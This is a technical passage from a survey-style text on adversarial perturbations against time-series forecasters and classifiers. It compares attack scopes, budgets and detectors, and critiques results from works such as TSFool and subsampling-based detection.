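Many forecasters feed back several steps at once. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes models that predict a chunk of L steps and use it as input for the next chunk. A 96-step forecast with L = 24 takes four rounds, so it feeds predictions back three times, compared with 95 times when predicting one step at a time. The study finds that error grows with the number of rounds, relative to the error when the model is given the true values each time. *Kairos* (2025), a pretrained forecaster, limits this growth by predicting several chunks in parallel. In weather forecasting, *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) found that error grew more slowly when a model predicted the distant state directly.

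None of these results involves an attacker, and a model's ordinary errors can accumulate even when the effect of a perturbation fades. Suppose a one-lag model with a = 0.9 makes a new error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step. After ten steps the accumulated error is 0.65, whereas the effect of an attacker's single change of 0.1 to the last reading has shrunk to 0.035.

Predicting all steps at once doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of a perturbation. If the data follow a one-lag process with coefficient a, the best direct forecast h steps ahead is aʰ · x, where x is the latest value. This is just as sensitive to a change in x as the step-by-step forecast. The two differ when the model has learned the process imperfectly. If the true a is 0.98 but a step-by-step model has learned 1.02, changing x by d changes its 24-step forecast by 1.61d. The forecast of a direct model that has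 learned the correct 24-step relationship changes by only 0.62d.

The results of Zhang and colleagues show no clear difference between the two designs among pretrained forecasters. The table averages their results for the black-box attack SimBA over eight datasets. An increase of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | Prediction | Average increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Step by step | 2.24 |
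| TimeMoE | Step by step | 0.77 |
| Chronos | Step by step | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | All at once | 1.35 |
| Moirai | All at once | 0.40 |
| UniTS | All at once | 0.07 |

The step-by-step models have a higher average, but the differences within each group are larger than the difference between the groups. The models also differ in size, training data and how they process the input. TimesFM may not have used feedback in this test, because it can output 128 steps at a time and the short-term forecasts needed at most 48.

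Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most cases, gradient attacks increased the error by a larger percentage for short forecasts than for long ones. They suggest this is because long forecasts have a larger error even without an attack, so the same added error is a smaller percentage. The exception was Moirai, which became more vulnerable at long horizons even though it predicts all steps at once.

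*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, such as broken relationships between channels, instead of adversarial changes. The squared errors of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai rose from below 0.7 on clean data to above 150 on faulty data, where they were the three highest of all the models. Moirai doesn't use its own predictions as input, so feedback can't be the only reason for this fragility.

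A cleaner comparison would be to train the same network on the same data twice, once to predict step by step and once to predict all steps at once, and then attack both versions with the same budget and horizon.

### Plotting the error against the horizon

An evaluator should plot the error at each horizon with and without the perturbation, and also how far the perturbation moved the forecast. Both are needed because a perturbation that moves a forecast towards the true value reduces the error. Averaging over all horizons, or taking the Euclidean length of the whole forecast, hides whether the effect grew with the horizon.

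The perturbation should stay the same at every horizon. Recomputing it for each horizon may produce stronger attacks, but the curve then also reflects how well each search went. If the attack targeted a particular step, as in the electricity experiment, the plot should mark that step. A curve for random noise of the same size helps show whether the model amplifies changes in general or only those the attacker chose.

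To isolate the effect of feedback, the evaluator can rerun the attacked forecast but feed back the clean predictions. For the temperature forecaster, lowering the last reading by 0.4 lowers the next four forecasts by these amounts:

| Values fed back | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered predictions | 0.24 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.265 |
| Clean predictions | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

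The difference between the rows is the part of the effect that passes through the model's own predictions. It is zero at the first step and makes up the whole effect by the fourth, when the altered reading has left the three-step window.

The clean and attacked runs of a probabilistic forecaster should use the same random numbers. In the one-lag model with a = 0.9 and σ = 1, changing the last reading by 0.4 moves the average forecast by 0.14 after ten steps. With separate random numbers and 200 samples per run, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of 0.21, which could easily hide the effect. Sharing the random numbers cancels the noise exactly in this model and should largely cancel it in many others.

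A logarithmic vertical axis makes the growth rate easier to read. In the one-lag model, the size of the shift in the forecast then plots as a straight line that rises if a is above 1 and falls if a is between 0 and 1. For other models, the evaluator should extend the plot to the longest horizon used in practice, because the first few steps may not show whether the effect lasts.

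## Comparing strength and detectability fairly

A sparse attack can look much weaker than a dense one, nearly as strong, or twice as strong, depending on which budget the tester holds equal. Detection results vary just as much with the size of the attacks, the number of false alarms the tester accepts, and the share of test windows under attack.

### Three budgets, three rankings

The dense attack on the earlier linear forecaster, with weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6), changes all six readings by 0.1. Its largest change is 0.1, its Euclidean length is 0.245 and its absolute changes add up to 0.6. The table shows how far an attacker can move the forecast within each of these limits.

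| Steps changed | Largest change 0.1 | Euclidean length 0.245 | Sum of changes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| Best two | 0.10 | 0.177 | 0.30 |
| Latest only | 0.06 | 0.147 | 0.36 |

In the first and last columns, all changes within an attack have the same size. In the middle column, the attacker makes each change proportional to the weight at that step, which is the best use of a Euclidean budget.

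Changing only the best two steps achieves 61% of the dense attack's effect when both attacks have the same largest change, and 89% when their perturbations have the same Euclidean length. But when the total change is the same, changing one step moves the forecast more than twice as far as spreading the change evenly over all steps.

The gap is wider if the model gives all n steps equal weight. Changing only k steps then produces k/n of the effect of changing all n under the first budget, √(k/n) under the second and the full effect under the third. For nine steps of a 96-step window, these fractions are 9%, 31% and 100%.

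Some scopes do equally well in this example. The best two steps are neighbours with weights of the same sign, so the sparse attack is also a constant block. A universal perturbation that raises the forecast does as well as a separate one for each input. Neither equality would hold for most neural networks.

The right budget depends on what limits the attacker. A cap on each change suits an attacker who must stay within a sensor's normal noise, and a limit on the Euclidean norm suits one with limited energy. A limit on the sum of absolute changes suits an attacker who pays for every unit of change, such as one sending real traffic through a mobile network to raise its measurements.

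The dense attack in such a comparison must also be feasible. If the windows overlap, the attack should give each reading a single altered value. Su and colleagues point out that attacking each window separately can assign contradictory values to the same reading, which no attacker could produce in real data.

### The same damage from different perturbations

Comparing perturbations that do equal damage is more useful for judging how detectable each one is. The four below all raise the forecast by 0.165.

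| Perturbation | Largest change | Euclidean length | Sum of changes | Largest jump inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps, best signs | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| Latest two steps | 0.165 | 0.233 | 0.33 | 0.165 |
| Latest step only | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.275 |
| All six steps raised equally | 0.254 | 0.622 | 1.52 | 0 |

The two-step attack is smaller than the dense one on every measure except the largest change. Raising all six steps equally takes a far larger total perturbation but causes no jump inside the window, so no single detector is best against all four attacks.

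### What detectors look for

The simplest detectors compare the differences between neighbouring readings with those in clean data. They should catch isolated spikes, the edges of a constant block and the sawtooth of a dense gradient attack, but miss slow changes. They work only if the clean series is smooth.

Other detectors flag outliers and should work best against sparse attacks, which need larger individual changes to do the same damage. But a reading in the middle of the normal range can change a lot without becoming an outlier.

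An auto-encoder adds up the reconstruction errors at all steps in the window, so it should catch dense attacks and long altered stretches more easily than a few small changes. However, it may reproduce a slow shift accurately, which would keep the error low.

*ReLATE+* (2025) detects attacks on classifiers using Fourier features, which describe patterns across the whole series, and wavelet features, which also capture brief, local changes. It uses whichever gives the higher detection score. On BasicMotions, a set of motion recordings, the Fourier features missed every attack, but the wavelet features caught them. This suggests using Fourier features to detect universal and other full-length perturbations, and wavelet features to detect sparse and window-wise ones, although *ReLATE+* did not sort its attacks by scope.

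A fourth group examines the model's internal features. One measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how quickly the number of neighbouring examples grows with distance from an input. Adversarial inputs often have unusual values because they lie in sparsely populated regions between ordinary examples. The measure should depend more on how far the features moved than on which time steps changed, so it could detect perturbations of any scope. It requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with commercial forecasters that return only predictions.

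A detector can also make several forecasts from parts of the same window and check whether they agree. *Detect, Repair and Audit* includes a version that withholds the latest part of the window, forecasts it from the earlier part and compares the forecast with the withheld readings. This should work well against attacks on the newest readings, including causal ones, because the earlier readings are still clean when such an attack begins.

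Two detectors can be compared fairly only if they have the same false alarm rate. Anand and Pappas measured how much forecasting error an attacker could cause per unit of perturbation while evading each of two detectors. They found 0.35 for an auto-encoder and 0.45 for a norm-based detector, and concluded that the auto-encoder offers more protection. But the auto-encoder's threshold produced four or five false alarms a month, while the norm-based detector's produced two or three a year. If the norm-based detector had been allowed as many false alarms, roughly 20 times more, it might have done as well or better.

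### Forecasts from shortened inputs

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, use the fact that TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM accept inputs of different lengths. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Split a window into shorter series, for example by taking the odd-numbered readings of a 480-step window as one series and the even-numbered readings as another.
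2. Forecast the same future period from each series.
3. Compute the correlation between the forecasts, which is 1 when they have the same shape.
4. Raise an alarm if the correlation is below a threshold set on clean windows.

The idea is that a perturbation tuned to the full window loses its effect when half the readings are missing. Two perturbations from an earlier example show when this should work. The sawtooth (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) and the block (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0) both move the simple temperature forecaster's output by 0.16, in opposite directions. Splitting the sawtooth leaves 0.4 at every odd step and −0.4 at every even step, so one forecast rises by 0.4 and the other falls by 0.4. Splitting the block raises the two forecasts by 0.36 and 0.16. The gap between the forecasts therefore changes by 0.8 for the sawtooth and only 0.2 for the block.

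By this reasoning, subsampling should detect perturbations that alternate quickly but often miss smooth ones, because a smooth bump looks much the same in every shortened series. Ma and colleagues did not test smooth perturbations.

Most of their tests used the dense black-box attack of Liu, Jiang and colleagues. Across the three forecasters and three energy datasets, the detector missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacked windows and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of clean ones. The 7.2% rate came from a threshold meant to allow 1.4%. The researchers had set that threshold by allowing one false alarm in only 69 clean windows, and a threshold that depends on one or two extreme values is bound to be imprecise.

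The detector also caught stronger attacks. On electricity data from northern Illinois, PGD raised TimesFM's squared error from 0.182 to 0.673, twice the error under the black-box attack, and the detector missed 1% of the attacked windows. However, none of these attacks was designed to make the forecasts agree.

### Sparse attacks on the subsampling detector

Ma and colleagues then tested a sparse attack that changed 40% of the 256 readings in each window. It raised the squared error to 0.311, nearly as high as the dense attack's 0.330. The detector compared forecasts from series that kept every fourth reading. It missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the dense ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% in both cases.

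Their explanation is that a sparse attack needs a larger change at each altered step to do similar damage, so leaving out some of those steps disturbs the forecast more. This is plausible, but the percentages imply a test set of about 103 windows, which means the detector missed one sparse attack and two dense ones, and that difference could easily be chance.

An attack on 40% of the steps is also barely sparse, because each 64-step series contained about 26 altered readings on average. If an attacker changed a single reading, only one of the four shortened series would contain it. Three of the six pairwise correlations would be unaffected, and averaging all six would reduce the measured disagreement. The detector might still raise an alarm, depending on how much that reading matters.

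Correlation also ignores differences in level. Two forecasts that correlate perfectly still do so after one is shifted up by five units at every step and the other down by five. With 128-step series from the same data, the detector missed 6.8% of dense attacks when it used correlation and 1.0% when it used either of two distance measures, which respond to differences in level. The distance measures also produced fewer false alarms. These results seem a good reason to prefer distance, although Ma and colleagues present them as evidence that the choice of measure matters little.

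They also examined the attacks that escaped detection. In seven of the 21 cases listed, the forecasting error was no higher than on clean data, so a missed attack isn't always a successful one. Others did serious damage, including one that tripled the mean absolute error from 0.406 to 1.245. Five of the six missed attacks listed for the Illinois data have sample numbers between 197 and 202. If the samples are in time order, the detector failed during one period, and an attacker who recognised such periods could exploit them.

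Ma and colleagues describe the sparse attack as adaptive, meaning designed with the defence in mind. A more demanding test would compute the perturbation from the average gradient over many possible subsamples and penalise disagreement between the forecasts. Choosing the subsamples at random, as they suggest, makes such an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can look for a perturbation that works on most choices. In their survey, Kurniawan and colleagues report that existing defences perform 6% to 23% worse under adaptive attacks.

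### Why BlackTreeS gave the opposite result

Sparse attacks were slightly easier to detect than dense ones in that experiment. BlackTreeS, the tree-search attack on classifiers by Ding and colleagues, mostly evaded the detector it was tested against. The table compares the two experiments. The BlackTreeS figures are averages over five classifiers, and the dense attack is AutoZOOM.

| | Subsampling test | BlackTreeS test |
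|---|---|---|
| Task | Forecasting electricity demand | Classifying gestures |
| Detector | Agreement between forecasts | Auto-encoder's reconstruction error |
| Extent of sparse changes | About 102 of 256 steps | At most about 100 positions in a 315-step series |
| What the comparison held roughly equal | Damage | Nominal cap on each change |
| Dense attacks caught | 98.1% | 91.8% |
| Sparse attacks caught | 99.0% | 14.3% |

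The most important difference is probably what each experiment held equal. The sparse forecasting attack needed larger individual changes to match the dense attack's damage. BlackTreeS had the same nominal cap as the dense attacks but changed fewer positions, so its total perturbation was smaller. An auto-encoder responds to that reduction because it adds up errors over the series.

The task also affects how much of the series an attack changes. BlackTreeS stops as soon as the label flips, whereas an attack meant to make a forecast as bad as possible uses its whole budget. Many of BlackTreeS's successful attacks may therefore have changed far fewer than 100 positions, while the forecasting attack changed 40% of the steps every time.

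The size of the changes that BlackTreeS made is less certain. Ding and colleagues give a Euclidean length of 0.08 as the limit for evading the auto-encoder. Spread evenly over 20 positions, that allows a change of only 0.018 at each, far below the cap of 0.3. Either the successful changes were tiny or the auto-encoder is less sensitive to concentrated changes than the 0.08 limit suggests. The paper doesn't report the typical size of the changes, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

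Neither experiment shows that sparse attacks in general are easy or hard to detect. A direct test would run sparse and dense attacks on one model, adjust them until they do equal damage, and apply both detectors to the successful attacks.

### How rarity changes a detector's score

Many papers summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

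F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 windows through a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean windows.

| Share attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 of 1,000 | 50 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 90 of 100 | 95 | 48.6% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 18 of 20 | 99 | 15.4% | 0.26 |

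The detector is equally good in all three rows, so a lower F1 for rarer attacks does not show that each attack is harder to detect. *INTARG* may report such a drop for its selective attacks.

High published scores can result from the opposite problem. The best detector in one comparison in *Detect, Repair and Audit* has an F1 of 0.965, with 96.9% precision, 96.2% recall and false alarms on 2.2% of clean windows. These figures imply that about 42% of the test windows were attacked. If 1% were attacked, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.46.

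Some of the paper's other F1 scores may actually be accuracies, meaning the share of windows judged correctly. Every figure for its dataset of 450 windows is a whole number divided by 450, to four decimal places. An accuracy would always have this form, but an ordinary F1 score usually would not. Accuracy is even more misleading when attacks are rare, because if 1% of windows are attacked, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

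The attacks in that paper were also very large. On the Illinois data, the sum of the black-box attack's squared changes was 2.4 times the sum of the clean window's squared deviations from its mean. A typical change was therefore about 1.6 standard deviations, so we can infer little about small perturbations from these results.

Overlapping windows also make the attack rate depend on whether we count readings or windows. If an attacker changes one reading in every thousand and the forecaster reads 96 steps at a time, moving forward one step each time, 0.1% of readings are altered but 9.6% of windows contain an altered reading. Each altered reading appears in 96 windows, so the detector has 96 chances to notice it.

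A tester should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the share of inputs attacked. Converting the false-alarm rate into alarms per day or year shows whether the detector is practical. At a 5% rate, a detector that checks hourly forecasts would raise 438 false alarms a year.

### TSFool and hiding among ordinary series

A detector or a person usually has no clean copy to compare an altered series with. They can only judge whether it looks like an ordinary member of its class. *TSFool*, by Wang and colleagues, builds an attack on this idea, using a measure called the camouflage coefficient:

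C = (distance to original class / spread of original class) / (distance to wrong class / spread of wrong class)

Each distance is measured from the altered series to the average series of the class, and the spread is the average distance of the class's members from that average series. Suppose an altered series is 3 units from its original class and 5 from the wrong one, and both classes have a spread of 2. Dividing each distance by the spread gives 1.5 and 2.5, so C is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A value above 1 means that the series is closer, relative to spread, to the class the model wrongly chose, so the label is arguably no longer a mistake.

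The attack first finds a series that the model already misclassifies even though it lies among others of its true class. It then moves the nearest correctly classified series of that class towards the misclassified one until the predicted label is about to change, and adds a little noise at random time steps to change it. Moving the series can alter every time step, so this is a point-wise attack, designed to be inconspicuous without being sparse.

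On ten UCR datasets, TSFool's average coefficient was 0.81, compared with 0.99 for PGD. TSFool also had the highest success rate, 87.8%, but that comparison is unfair. On four datasets with two classes, the success rate of HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, exactly equals the classifier's clean accuracy. This would happen if HopSkipJump changed every label, because the classifier's mistakes would become correct and count as failed attacks. TSFool starts only from correctly labelled series, so it can reach 100%.

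Wang and colleagues ran two studies with 65 volunteers, using heartbeat recordings. In the first, each volunteer saw seven series altered by TSFool and chose whether each fitted its original class or the wrong class better. They chose the original class in 57% of answers and the wrong one in 36%, and the rest were neutral. For two of the seven series, a clear majority chose the wrong class, as the classifier had.

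In the second study, volunteers compared TSFool's version of a series with PGD's and chose the one that better fitted the original class. They chose TSFool's in 87% of answers, and a majority preferred it for each of the seven series. But PGD's perturbations on this dataset were about twice as large (9.2% of the data's range, compared with 4.4%), so the volunteers may have responded to size alone. Neither study had people judge whether a series had been altered, which is a more direct test of whether they notice an attack.

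The detector tests have the same problem. For each attack, the table shows the average share of altered series that four standard anomaly detectors caught and the average size of the perturbations relative to the data's range.

| Attack | Size | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.7% | 49% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| C&W | 5.2% | 13% | 12% | 7% | 34% |
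| HopSkipJump | 3.9% | 16% | 11% | 23% | 51% |
| TSFool | 4.6% | 10% | 8% | 13% | 32% |

TSFool was much harder to detect than PGD, whose perturbations were five times larger. Its advantage over C&W, which made changes of similar size, was at most four percentage points, and C&W was harder to detect with the local outlier factor. The detectors were poor, with a precision of at most 28%, so evading them is weak evidence that an attack would evade a detector built to catch adversarial perturbations.

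The results may also be based on few independent examples. TSFool makes a batch of variants from each original series, and the number of altered series in every dataset is a multiple of 20. If the batch size was 20, the 140 altered heartbeats came from only seven originals.

### The scopes side by side

In the table below, E marks cells based on earlier experiments, and R marks cells based on the reasoning above or on arithmetic. The percentages come from different models, data and budgets, so they cannot be used to rank the scopes.

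| Scope | Strength | Cost | Knowledge needed | Likely detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | Strongest possible under a cap on each change, if the search is good (R) | One gradient for a single-step attack; about 97 queries to estimate one for 96 steps (R) | Whole input, with gradients or many queries (R) | Subsampling, which caught at least 91% of dense attacks on three forecasters (E) |
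| Window-wise | 61% of the dense effect for the best constant block in the six-weight example (R) | 170 queries to try every position and sign of a 12-step block in 96 steps (R) | Model outputs and control of one stretch (R) | Jumps at the edges, or wavelet features; smooth edges would weaken both (R) |
| Sparse | One value per window caused 14% to about half of the dense damage to forecasts (E) | Roughly 225 to 265 queries per round of tree search on gesture data (R) | Usually the whole input, with gradients or queries (R) | Outlying values (R); subsampling when 40% of steps change (E) |
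| Universal | 58% of the accuracy loss from BIM, averaged over 54 datasets (E) | High once, then almost nothing per input (R) | Example inputs and a model, but nothing about the new input (R) | Averaging many windows to recover the repeated pattern (R) |
| Causal | 43.5% of voice commands changed, compared with 90.5% when the attacker had the whole recording (E) | From one network pass to a new optimisation at every step (E) | Data so far, and often a prediction of what follows (R) | Comparing new readings with a forecast from earlier clean ones (R) |
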